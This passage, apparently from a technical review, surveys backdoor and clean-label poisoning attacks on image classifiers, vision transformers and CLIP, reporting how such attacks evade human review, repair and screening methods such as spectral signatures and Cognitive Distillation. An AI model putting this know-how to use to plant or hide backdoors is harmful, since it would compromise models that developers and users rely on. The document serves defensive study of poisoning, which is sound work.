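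$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE} + \lambda_S\,\text{SLOL}(\tilde{\theta},\theta^*) + \lambda_P\,\|\tilde{\theta}-\theta^*\|_2$$

The suspect model has weights *θ̃* and the copy has weights *θ\**. CE is the ordinary classification loss on the trusted images. SLOL is high when the copy arranges its features for the classes the same way as the suspect model, so lowering it forces the copy to rearrange them. The last term keeps the weights close to their original values. The two values of *λ* set how much each term counts. Training on trusted images preserves the features the model needs for normal pictures, but not its response to the trigger.

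Lukas and Kerschbaum detect a backdoor by searching for a pattern that misleads the suspect model but not the repaired copy. They measure success with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

On CIFAR-10, five poisoned images with a visible patch were enough for a 69% attack success rate, with an AUC of only 0.56. With 20 poisoned images, the success rate rose to 99% and the AUC to 0.80. The table gives results for ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNet. The last two columns show the attack success rate after repair with different amounts of trusted data.

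| Attack | Attack success | Detection (AUC) | After repair, 1% trusted | After repair, 2.5% trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch, wrong labels | 97% | 0.97 | 20% | 4% |
| Label-consistent | 46% | 0.55 | 7% | 2% |
| Reflection | 74% | 1.00 | 3% | 1% |
| Warping | 20% | 0.63 | 2% | 1% |

The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues was almost undetectable, but repair removed it. Lukas and Kerschbaum count a repair as successful if it reduces attack success to 5% or less and lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. By this standard, repair worked against all six existing attacks they tested, with 1% trusted data on CIFAR-10 (500 images) and 2.5% on ImageNet (about 31,000 images). The ImageNet amount is a lot for a small organisation to check. The ImageNet figures are also rough, because the researchers trained only three models for each detection setting and ran each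 repair once.

Repair was much less successful on a transformer. Lukas and Kerschbaum also tested a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and text, that uses a ViT to process images. With 1% trusted data, they could reliably detect a backdoor in the model, but for most attacks they could not remove it without losing more than two points of accuracy. A full repair lowered accuracy by up to eight points.

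They also designed two attacks to withstand their own repair method. One used only poisoned data and still succeeded at least 35% of the time after repair, but it was easy to detect. The other, which required control of the whole training process, succeeded at least 75% of the time after repair, with a detection AUC of at most 0.66. The trade-off between surviving repair and avoiding detection therefore held, at least in these tests, for attackers who only supply data, but not for those who run the training.

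A low attack success rate after repair may also give too much reassurance. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that defences can neutralise the original trigger while leaving a backdoor that other patterns still activate. They worked with convolutional networks and did not test Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair method, but the same doubt applies to any repair tested only with the original trigger, including the removal of backdoor directions from ViTs. For a model like CLIP, where detection worked better than repair, a developer who finds a backdoor may be safer discarding the model and training a new one on more strictly checked data.

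## 2024 to 2026: poisoned images made for transformers and tested on people

The 2021 and 2022 tests showed people images made to mislead convolutional networks. *Megatron* (December 2024) tested people on clean-label poisoned images made for vision transformers. The attack uses a hidden trigger, so the trigger doesn't appear in the poisoned images.

### Fifty viewers and eighty poisoned pictures

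The researchers recruited 50 students and faculty members aged 20 to 30, explained the attack and confirmed that the participants understood it. The researchers then picked 80 poisoned images at random from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the German traffic signs.

In one test, viewers saw each poisoned image to the right of its clean original and rated their similarity from 1 (very different) to 5 (exactly the same). More than half of the poisoned images scored above 4.9. If each score is the average of all 50 viewers' ratings, 45 ratings of 5 and five ratings of 4 would give a score of 4.9.

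The other test is more informative, because ratings depend partly on how people use a scale. Viewers again saw a clean picture beside its poisoned version, this time in random order, and had to choose the poisoned one. For about half of the images, fewer than 48% of the choices were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *Megatron* describes this as similar to random guessing.

That description is accurate for the half of the images it covers. If all 50 viewers judged every image, the rate for each image has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a measured 48% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 34% to 62%. Guessing alone would put about 44% of the images at 48% or lower.

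The paper's text gives little detail about the other half of the images, which appear only as part of a curve. People's overall accuracy depends on that half. If everyone was guessing, the lower half of the images would average about 44% and the upper half about 56%. If the upper half averaged 80% instead, viewers would have been right 62% of the time overall, the same as for the faint checkerboard trigger in the *Poison Ink* test. The overall accuracy across all 4,000 answers would have settled the question, with an uncertainty of only about 1.5 points. Even a few recognisable images would help an auditor, who could then search for others like them.

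*Megatron* also reports no comparison with an obvious trigger. Nguyen and Tran included a visible patch in their 2021 test, and viewers spotted it more than 90% of the time, so those viewers must have been paying attention. In the *Megatron* test, viewers who clicked at random would have scored the same 50% as careful viewers who saw no difference.

According to the description of the test, viewers judged poisoned versions of pictures from the target class, which are what an auditor would find in the training set. The description doesn't mention the images shown to the finished model, where the trigger appears, yet *Megatron* cites the same study as evidence that people can hardly make out the trigger.

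The viewers saw each poisoned image next to its clean original, a large advantage over an auditor. People who can't find the altered picture in such a pair are unlikely to find it among thousands of unfamiliar ones. A program could have found the difference by subtracting one picture from the other, so the test measures only what people can see. Most of the pictures were small, 32 by 32 pixels in the two CIFAR datasets and 64 by 64 in TinyImageNet. The same kind of change might be easier to see in a full-size photograph.

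### How many poisoned images the attack needs

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on about 78% of triggered images at a poison rate of 2% and on about 94% at 10%. *Megatron* defines the poison rate as the poisoned share of all training images. The table shows how many images a 2% rate would require.

| Dataset | Training images per class | Poisoned images at 2% | Attack success at 2% | Attack success at 10% |
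|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 77.9% | 94.5% |
| Traffic signs | about 900 on average | about 780 | 78.0% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 1,000 | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 500 | 2,000 | 80.0% | 96.6% |

The numbers for the last two datasets are hard to reconcile with a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned image must belong to the target class. A class in CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images, so an attacker could not poison 1,000 of them. If the attacker added new pictures instead of altering existing ones, a 10% rate on TinyImageNet would require more than 10,000 extra pictures of one class when every other class has 500, and anyone who counted the images in each class would notice.

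The rates would make more sense as shares of the target class, which is how some other papers calculate them. A rate of 2% on CIFAR-10 would then mean 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the training set. An auditor who randomly sampled 500 training images would find about ten poisoned ones under the stated definition, but only about one under the per-class definition.

The researchers made the poisoned images with one vision transformer and tested them on three others. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 81% to 96% of the time, so an attacker may not need to know exactly which transformer the developer will train.

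The older warping trigger from *WaNet* did much worse on transformers. *Megatron* reports that it succeeded about 5% to 20% of the time across the four datasets, although Subramanya and colleagues measured 41.8% on a ViT-Base. These figures come from researchers comparing a rival attack with their own, and the training conditions differed. Still, they suggest that an attacker might need a stronger, more visible warp for some transformers.

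### One poisoned picture among five

Developers with too few training photographs sometimes use an image generator to make more from them. An attacker who can tamper with this step can poison the generated pictures. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, from February 2026, tested whether people would notice the poisoning.

Twenty participants first learned what backdoor triggers typically look like. They then tried to pick the one poisoned picture from each group of five, with 200 groups for each of three datasets. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. Participants were wrong 80.78% of the time on pictures from CIFAR-10, 80.43% on pictures from ten ImageNet classes and 79.45% on pictures of cars.

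These results are much more precise than *Megatron*'s. All three percentages are consistent with 4,000 answers per dataset, so every participant apparently judged every group. With that many answers, chance would typically shift the rate by up to about 1.2 points either way, and all three rates are within that distance of 80%. Even at the upper end of the range for cars, *d′* would be less than 0.1. If viewers had seen the poison as clearly as the 2021 viewers saw *WaNet*'s warping, they would have picked the right picture more than half the time.

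The task resembled an audit more closely in that participants did not see the poisoned picture next to its clean original. The mix of pictures was also realistic for this attack, which poisoned 20% of the target class. But participants knew that every group contained exactly one poisoned picture, which an auditor would not know.

The use of generated pictures may also have made the task harder. The researchers point out that flaws in such pictures make a trigger harder to identify. An odd texture could come from the generator or the attacker, so the result may not apply to collections of real photographs.

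The attack mainly targeted two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The researchers used a vision transformer, ViT-Small, only to test whether poisons prepared with a ResNet-18 also work on other models. The table compares the success rates with the results of the human test.

| Pictures | People's error rate (guessing: 80%) | Attack success on ResNet-18 | Attack success on ViT-Small |
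|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.8% | 98.3% | 84.9% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 80.4% | 72.4% | 50.0% |
| Faces | not tested | 97.6% | 98.2% |

On the first two datasets, people did no better than guessing, and the attack worked on a transformer at least half the time. The transformer was less vulnerable than the ResNet-18 on those two datasets and about equally vulnerable on the faces. The attacker had prepared the poisons with the same type of network as the ResNet-18, which probably helped the attack on that model. The datasets were small, with only 100 original photographs per class.

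### When nobody says that a picture is poisoned

In both studies, participants knew that one of the pictures in front of them was poisoned. An auditor who opens an ordinary training set doesn't know whether any of its images are poisoned, and may not be looking for anything unusual.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) suggests what happens without such a warning, though it studied attacks on a different type of system, models that learn from people's choices which of two generated pictures is better. Three annotators judged each of 120 pairs that included a clean-label poison made by feature collision. They flagged 0.83% of the poisoned pictures, or one in 120.

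The annotators also preferred the poisoned picture to the worse picture beside it in 91.67% of the pairs, which gave the attacker the label the attack needed. The model would then learn from that preference. A second reviewer would probably agree with the annotators' choices, because the poisoned picture did look better.

*The Alignment Illusion* describes its study as small and its evidence as limited. Annotators who rarely flag anything would produce a figure similar to the 0.83% even if they could see the changes when asked to look for them, so it is better evidence of what people do in routine work than of what they can see.

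*Silent Branding Attack* (2025), a study of image generators that learn to add a company's logo, gave participants a task closer to an auditor's. Acting as model trainers, they decided whether to accept or reject each picture, considering its quality, how well it matched its description and whether it looked manipulated. Neither study of poisoned pictures for image classifiers asked people to make this decision.

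### Sunglasses, fake beards and tennis balls

The trigger shown to the trained model can also be an ordinary object that people see clearly and have no reason to question. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an employee who wears a particular pair of sunglasses so that a face-recognition system mistakes him for the chief executive.

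An attacker can rarely plant this backdoor with real photographs of the chief executive wearing the sunglasses, although a reviewer would have no grounds for removing them, since they would be unaltered and correctly labelled. Dao and colleagues tried this method on five pairs of people, and it never worked for four of the pairs. Turner and colleagues' plain trigger had also mostly failed on correctly labelled pictures.

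In the fifth pair, the success rate was 35.0% when such photographs made up 5% of the target person's pictures and 81.5% when they made up 10%. The researchers think the target's own eyeglasses were the cause, since they may have resembled the sunglasses. Even before they added any photographs, the model mistook the other person in sunglasses for the target about 26% of the time. Removing training pictures with strong features of the trigger greatly reduced the success rate. A reviewer therefore has reason to be more suspicious of an accessory that appears mostly in one person's pictures, even if every picture is genuine.

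The attack that did work uses hidden-trigger poisons made from ordinary photographs of the target, so the object never appears in the training set. Dao, Doan and Wong, in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, a later version of the research published in 2026, tested this on two collections of photographs:

- The face collection had 12,675 ordinary pictures of 100 people. The researchers also took 9,790 pictures of ten volunteers with seven accessories, including sunglasses and a fake beard.
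- The animal collection had 14,081 ordinary pictures of 46 species, plus 1,406 pictures of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book.

The attacks used 26 to 30 altered photographs, less than 0.3% of the training images. The table compares them with two attacks in which the object is visible in the training set. For the animals, the first column of results is for pictures with the object pasted in digitally. All the figures are for models in which every layer was trained, and the last column gives the best of three methods.

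| Object | Object visible, correct label | Object visible, wrong label | Object absent, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 0.0% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 0.1% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Phone | 0.0% | 56.4% | 61.5% |

As with other hidden-trigger poisons, a person could not find the poisoned pictures used for the last column by checking labels or looking for the object. The lower rates for animals are not surprising, because a tennis ball can be anywhere in a picture and at any size, while sunglasses are always on the face.

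These results come from convolutional networks. Dao and colleagues tested one transformer, the small model DeiT-tiny, with the tennis ball as the trigger. The attack succeeded 21.5% of the time with poisons made for that model and 37.2% with poisons made for four models at once. Against each of the three convolutional networks in the same comparison, poisons made for that network succeeded at least 81.5% of the time.

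Subramanya and colleagues had found the reverse for hidden triggers, which worked better on ViT-Base than on the convolutional networks they tested. They trained only the last layer and used a digital patch as the trigger, while Dao and colleagues trained every layer and used a real object. Dao and colleagues tested only one small transformer and one object, so their result doesn't show that transformers in general resist this attack.

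It is also uncertain how well the altered photographs would pass a careful inspection. In the 2024 version, Dao and colleagues found that stronger changes left clearly visible noise. They reduced it by limiting the changes differently, which raised the PSNR, the similarity score discussed earlier, from 29.8 to 36.9 dB. When they amplified the difference between an altered photograph and its original, the outline of the sunglasses or the beard appeared. An auditor who had the originals could do the same. The 2026 conference paper describes the changes as imperceptible but reports no test on people.

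An ordinary object also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because other people wear it too. In the 2024 experiments, a model with the sunglasses backdoor mistook other people in sunglasses for the target in 13.9% of pictures, and the rate for the fake beard was 12.5%. The researchers reduced these rates to 2.5% and 3.9%. Even then, when the person meant to use the beard backdoor wore a similar-looking object instead, the model chose the target about half the time, compared with less than 1% for sunglasses. A company might therefore discover such a backdoor because the system keeps misidentifying people who wear a certain accessory, even if its reviewers found nothing in the training set.

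### Attention maps that look normal

Attention maps have also become less reliable for finding a trigger. *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, 2025) reports a trigger that causes no visible anomaly in a ViT's attention.

*DetectViT* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with faint triggers in general. An obvious patch draws all of a transformer's attention heads to the same small area, so it stands out on an attention map. A faint trigger spread over the whole image has no dominant area, and different heads respond to it differently. A normal-looking map is therefore also weak evidence that an image shown to the finished model is clean. The paper's proposed detection method compares the heads with one another instead of relying on one bright spot.

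## Screening a training set by machine, from 2018 to 2026

A training set can contain millions of pictures, too many for people to inspect, and the tests described so far suggest that people would miss many poisoned pictures anyway. Developers can instead screen the set automatically. Most screening methods first train a model on the untrusted pictures, then use it to give each picture a suspicion score. The developer deletes the highest-scoring pictures and trains the final model on the rest. The first model may have a backdoor, but the developer uses it only for screening.

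Each method checks for a particular trace of poisoning, such as unusual features or a label that doesn't fit the picture. Many of these traces come from the trigger, so a method that works well on visible triggers may miss hidden-trigger poisons.

### A shift in one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a trace in a network's features. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of planes with one coloured pixel and labels them "bird". The network learns to respond strongly to the pixel, which shifts the features of all the poisoned "birds" in a common direction, away from those of real birds. The method looks for this shift as follows:

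1. Train a network on the whole set and collect the features of every picture labelled "bird" from one of the last layers.
2. Calculate the average of these features and subtract it from the features of each picture.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
4. Measure how far each picture lies along that direction, and square the distance to get its score.
5. Delete the pictures with the highest scores. The number to delete is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned pictures the defender expects.
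6. Repeat this for every other class, then train a new network from scratch.

The score of picture *i* is:

$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\right)^2$$

*R*(*x*ᵢ) holds the picture's features, *R̂* is the class average, and *v* is the main direction, scaled to length 1.

Suppose a class has ten pictures and the network has two features. Four clean pictures have the features (13, 19), four others have (21, 13), and the two poisoned ones have (32, 36). The average is (20, 20), and subtracting it gives (−7, −1), (1, −7) and (12, 16). The differences vary most along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Every clean picture lies at −5 along it, and the poisoned ones lie at 12 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.8 = 20. The scores are the squares of these positions, 25 and 400. A defender who expects two poisoned pictures deletes the three highest-scoring pictures, which are both poisoned ones and one clean one.

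The method fails if the clean pictures differ too much from one another. Suppose their features are (1, 28) and (33, 4) instead. The average is still (20, 20), but the main direction is now (0.8, −0.6), which separates the two kinds of clean picture. Every clean picture scores 400 and the poisoned ones score 0, so the method deletes three clean pictures.

More generally, suppose poisoned pictures make up a share *ε* of the class and their average lies a distance *Δ* from the clean average. They then add *ε*(1 − *ε*)*Δ*² to the variance in that direction. In both examples, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25² = 100. The variance in the other direction, which comes from the clean pictures, is 20 in the first example and 320 in the second. Tran and his co-authors proved that the method can reliably separate the two groups if:

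$$\Delta^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here *σ*² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The method is guaranteed to work if *Δ* is at least 7.7*σ* when 10% of the class is poisoned, or at least 24.5*σ* when 1% is poisoned. It can also work when *Δ* is smaller.

Tran and his co-authors tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to a class of 5,000. With 500, screening left at most 7 poisoned pictures in any test on their main network. With 250, it left at most 24 in all but one test, where 57 remained. The backdoor had also worked least well in that test, with a success rate of 74.2%, so the network had probably learned a weaker response to the trigger. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points higher than for a network trained on clean data. The method didn't work when they applied it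 to the pixels instead of the features.

The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the method deletes pictures from all ten classes. A defender who expects up to 250 poisoned pictures would delete 375 from each class, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of those would be clean, which is 7% of the clean training data.

Spectral signatures mostly failed on the poisons in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, perhaps partly because the researchers trained only the network's last layer. The layers that produce the features did not change, so training couldn't strengthen any signal that the poisoned pictures shared. The same problem would probably arise with the ViT-Base that Subramanya and colleagues poisoned, because they also trained only the last layer.

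The method is still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it to federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant screens its own pictures as the first stage of the defence.

### Two groups in one class

Activation clustering, another method from 2018, also compares features within a class. As Tejankar and colleagues describe it, it splits each class into two groups of images with similar features and treats the class as poisoned if the groups differ greatly in size. A class of 5,000 birds and 250 mislabelled planes might split into birds and planes. But a clean class could also split unevenly, such as when a few of its images are drawings instead of photographs.

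Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, compared both methods on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. After screening, they trained a new model and measured its accuracy on pictures with the trigger. Accuracy on clean pictures was about 87% before screening, so a result near 87% means screening removed the backdoor. The correctly labelled poisons in the table are the label-consistent kind from Turner and colleagues, which contain the trigger.

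| Poisoned pictures | Poison rate | No screening | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, test 1 | 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% |
| Wrong labels, test 2 | 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% |
| Wrong labels, test 3 | 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% |
| Wrong labels, test 4 | 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| Correct labels, test 5 | 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| Correct labels, test 6 | 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% |

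Activation clustering made almost no difference when the labels were wrong. Spectral signatures removed the backdoor in both tests with correct labels but failed in three of the four tests with wrong labels, although the method was designed for that kind of attack. The number of poisoned pictures may partly explain these failures. Khaddaj and colleagues define the poison rate as a share of the whole training set, so 5% would be 2,500 pictures, five times as many as in the largest test by Tran and colleagues.

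Khaddaj and colleagues also point out that an attacker who knows about such a defence can design poisons whose features don't form a separate group. Hidden-trigger poisons may already have this property, since spectral signatures couldn't separate most of them from clean pictures. Activation clustering relies on the same kind of separation, so it would probably miss many of them too.

### Predictions that need few pixels

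Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, introduced Cognitive Distillation, which measures how much of a picture a model needs to produce the same output. For each picture *x*, the method searches for a mask *m* with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, and a value of 0 replaces it with random colour. The best mask is the one that minimises:

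$$\|f(x)-f(x_{cp})\|_1+\alpha\|m\|_1+\beta\,\text{TV}(m)$$

The first term is the difference between the model's outputs for the original picture and the masked picture *x*_cp. The second is the sum of the mask values, so it is lower when the mask keeps less of the picture. The third, TV, is lower when neighbouring pixels have similar mask values, which favours smooth masks. The constants *α* and *β* weight the last two terms.

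Suppose a picture has 1,024 pixels (32 by 32), *α* is 0.01 and *β* is 0. The total is then the change in the output plus 0.01 for each pixel kept. Keeping every pixel leaves the output unchanged, so the total is 10.24. If the picture contains a trigger of 9 pixels, keeping only those might change the output by 0.5, for a total of 0.59. In a clean picture of a bird, keeping 9 pixels might change the output by 20, for a total of 20.09, while keeping 300 might change it by 1, for a total of 4. The mask with the lowest total therefore keeps far more pixels in the clean picture. The method marks a picture as suspicious if its mask values add up to much less than those of most other pictures.

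Huang and colleagues tested 12 attacks on six types of convolutional network, with 5% of the training pictures poisoned. They measured detection with the AUC, this time for separating poisoned pictures from clean ones instead of poisoned models from clean ones. The average AUC was 0.96 for Cognitive Distillation, 0.83 for activation clustering and 0.64 for spectral signatures. They attribute the low score for spectral signatures to the fact that the method requires knowing which class the attacker targeted.

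Cognitive Distillation also worked well when the trigger covered the whole picture, with an AUC of 0.96 for WaNet's warping. For these triggers, the masks usually kept only a small, scattered part of the pattern. To check whether so little of the pattern was enough, the researchers trained new models on pictures with triggers reduced to cover about 40% of the picture. The attacks worked about as well as before.

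The AUC was 0.99 for the label-consistent attack, which shows that correct labels don't prevent detection when the trigger is in the training pictures. The tests also included an attack named after the feature collision of Shafahi and colleagues, and its AUC was also 0.99. But the researchers counted it among the attacks with a trigger covering the whole picture, so this result isn't evidence that the method finds hidden-trigger poisons. A picture of an iPod poisoned in that way contains no trigger for the mask to keep, and the changes that give it a mountain bike's features are spread over the whole picture. The model might therefore need as many pixels to produce the same output as it does for a clean picture of an iPod.

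### Patches that change other pictures

PatchSearch, the method by Tejankar and colleagues described earlier, scores a picture by pasting its most influential patch onto 1,000 other pictures and counting how many of them move to the original picture's group.

To save time, the method scores only about 6% of the training set this way. It scores two random pictures from each of its 1,000 groups, drops the quarter of the groups with the lowest scores and repeats this until no groups are left. It then uses the 20 most suspicious patches to train a separate classifier, which checks all the pictures.

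The table adds a higher poison rate and the attack success rates to the ViT-Base result given earlier. In both tests, the poisoned pictures really showed the target class.

| Poison rate | Poisoned pictures found | Pictures deleted | Share of deleted pictures that were poisoned | Attack success before screening | Attack success after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98.8% | 1,567 | 48.3% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
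| 1.0% | 99.0% | 2,368 | 59.5% | 51.2% | 1.5% |

Even a model trained on clean data put 0.5% of the triggered pictures in the attacker's class, so screening removed almost all of the backdoor's effect.

PatchSearch deleted about 6,000 of the 127,000 pictures in a clean training set, more than from either poisoned set. The method trains its classifier on the 20 most suspicious patches even if none of them is a trigger. The deletions reduced accuracy only slightly, but a developer can't tell from their number whether someone poisoned the set. Looking at the 20 patches would be more helpful. In the poisoned sets, more than 96% of those patches came from poisoned pictures, so a person would probably see the same sticker repeatedly.

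PatchSearch works best when the model used for screening has learned the backdoor well. When a ResNet-18 was trained with one method, the attack succeeded only 14.2% of the time, and PatchSearch could not detect it reliably. The researchers instead screened the data with the ViT-Base, then trained the ResNet-18 on the remaining images. A model that is easy to attack can therefore be useful for screening, even if the developer plans to use another.

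The method also requires a guess at the trigger's size. If the guess is wrong, most patches get similar scores, so the researchers suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one whose scores vary most relative to their average. This doesn't help with warping or hidden-trigger poisons, because neither puts a patch in the training pictures.

### Pictures without close neighbours

Spectral signatures and activation clustering sort pictures by class, which isn't possible when the pictures have captions instead of class labels, as in CLIP's training data. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.01% of the training set was enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on captioned pictures.

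Such a low rate can make the poisoned pictures easier to detect. In a random batch of 1,024 pictures, a poison rate of 0.01% means that a poisoned picture is usually the only one. Its features mostly reflect the trigger, so even the most similar clean pictures are far away. The simplest score is the distance to the picture's *k*-th nearest neighbour in the batch, for example the 16th. Another score, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), also takes into account how close together the neighbours are:

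$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

*NN*ₖ(*q*) is the set of the *k* nearest neighbours of picture *q*, and *k*-dist is the distance from a picture to its own *k*-th neighbour. If this distance is 0.9 for *q* and 0.6 for each of its neighbours, the SLOF is 1.5. A picture in an evenly filled area has a SLOF of about 1.

The researchers trained CLIP models on about 2.3 million captioned pictures, using either a ViT-B/16 or a ResNet-50 to process the images. The table shows the results for the ViT. In the first four rows, the attacker also changed the captions. In the last row, the attacker pasted the patch only on pictures whose captions already mentioned the target, "banana".

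| Poisoned pictures | Poison rate | Attack success | AUC: neighbour distance | AUC: SLOF | AUC: Cognitive Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Blended pattern | 0.1% | 95.8% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Wavy stripes | 0.1% | 82.9% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Warping | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Patch, original captions | 0.07% | 19.0% | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

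The neighbour-based scores worked well on the ViT except in the clean-label test. Cognitive Distillation was much less reliable than in the 2023 tests on convolutional networks. Its AUC of 0.08 for the patch means it nearly always scored poisoned pictures as less suspicious than clean ones. With the ResNet-50, it reached 0.97 for the patch but only 0.49 when the captions were unchanged.

Even a high AUC can mean many false alarms in a set this large. At the patch's AUC of 0.98, an average of about 35,000 clean pictures in the set of 2.3 million look more suspicious than a given poisoned one. At the best AUC in the clean-label test, 0.71, that number is about 650,000, which is too many for a developer to check by hand.

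The clean-label backdoor was also weak on the ViT, which might partly explain why its traces were faint. Weakness can't be the whole explanation, because warping succeeded even less often and was still easy to detect. On the ResNet-50, the clean-label attack succeeded 95.0% of the time and the SLOF had an AUC of 0.97. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest screening with a ResNet-50 before training another model, such as a ViT. This makes sense for a patch that both models learn, but it might not work for poisons made to exploit one transformer's features, which could look normal when screened with a ResNet-50.

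To test screening as a defence, the researchers removed the most suspicious 10% of the pictures and retrained the ResNet-50 version. The success rate fell below 1% for most attacks, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Removing 1% was enough to defend against the patch, and 5% against the other triggers. Since only 0.01% of the set contained the patch in this test, at least 99 of every 100 deleted pictures were clean. Many web pictures seem to be of little use for training anyway. Some of those the method ranked as most suspicious showed only a notice that the original image was no longer available.

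Scoring took 15 minutes on four processors, compared with 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. But the developer first has to train a model on the untrusted data, which took about 100 processor-hours. The study did not test hidden-trigger poisons. The scores depend only on how isolated a picture's features are, and a poisoned picture of an iPod might not be isolated if the set contains many pictures of mountain bikes with similar features.

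### Labels that contradict the picture

A multimodal language model can answer questions about a picture, so a developer can use one to check whether the picture's label is right. *VDC* (2023) proposes asking the model questions about what the picture shows, then comparing the answers with the label. If the answers describe a cat but the label is "dog", the method marks the picture as suspicious.

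Checking whether each image matches its label works on dirty-label poisons because adding a trigger doesn't change the image's main subject. A stop sign with a small sticker is still a stop sign, so the checking model can flag the label "speed limit" as wrong without detecting the sticker. The method doesn't need features from a model trained on the poisoned set, and it also finds accidental labelling mistakes.

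In a clean-label poison, the image matches its label. In the CLIP tests, for example, a picture of a truck with its caption changed to "a photo of a banana" would stand out, but a picture of a banana with a patch added and its original caption would pass.

The checking model could also have a backdoor. Huang and colleagues note that many multimodal models use CLIP encoders trained on unscreened web data. If a checking model had learned the trigger in the poisoned pictures, it might confirm their wrong labels.

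### Why a trigger can look like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can detect backdoors in general without assumptions about the data or the attack. Many screening methods treat poisoned pictures as outliers, an idea from a branch of statistics that deals with corrupted data. Researchers in that field usually assume something about the clean data, such as that its values roughly follow a bell curve. No one has a comparable description of a clean collection of photographs, so there is no general rule for deciding which patterns don't belong.

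They support this with two kinds of example. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats as the trigger, without changing the labels. The trained models then tended to classify other pictures as cats when a hat was added. A picture of a cat with a hat is plausible and correctly labeled, so a method that deletes such pictures would also have to delete real photographs of cats with hats.

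In the second, nobody had altered the training set. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", even when the picture mainly showed something else. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adding antlers made CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". An attacker could use either object as a trigger without poisoning any pictures.

Later screening of real data found a similar case. Among the most suspicious pictures in their captioned web collection, Huang and colleagues found similar images of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. These appeared 798 times, about 0.03% of the set. When the researchers added a trigger reconstructed from their CLIP model to ImageNet pictures, the model predicted the cake 92.4% of the time. A trigger reconstructed from a public model trained on a larger collection worked 98.9% of the time. They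 describe this as an unintentional backdoor.

Cognitive Distillation can also pick out natural features. The 2023 study applied it to a model that predicted gender from celebrity portraits. Blond hair and heavy makeup were the most over-represented features among the pictures that needed the fewest pixels. The model had learned this shortcut from biased data, without an attacker planting it.

These examples illustrate the argument but don't formally prove it. Some attacks are still easy to detect, such as a yellow square on 500 mislabelled signs. But every method depends on an assumption, so it can miss attacks that don't fit the assumption and flag clean data that does. The table shows how this applies to the methods in this section. Where no one has tested a method on hidden-trigger poisons, the third column gives the result expected from how the method works.

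| Method | Assumed trace of poisoning | Would a hidden-trigger poison leave it? | Clean data that could look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Features shifted along the main direction of a class | Mostly not, in a test on ten pairs of classes | A class with very varied pictures |
| Activation clustering | A small separate group within a class | Probably not reliably | A few drawings among photographs |
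| Cognitive Distillation | Output that depends on few pixels | Probably not | Blond hair in portraits |
| PatchSearch | A small patch that changes other pictures' groups | No, the patch is absent | A tennis ball |
| Neighbour distance and SLOF | Features far from those of other pictures | Unclear | Notices about missing images |
| Image-label check | A label that contradicts the picture | No, the label is correct | An honest labelling mistake |

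### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature as any property that a picture either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let *g*(*k*) be a model's average output for pictures with the feature when exactly *k* other pictures with it are in the training set. A higher output means the model is more confident in the given label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more picture:

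$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

A picture of a rare dog breed teaches a model a lot about other dogs of that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Adding another picture with grass in it changes the model little.

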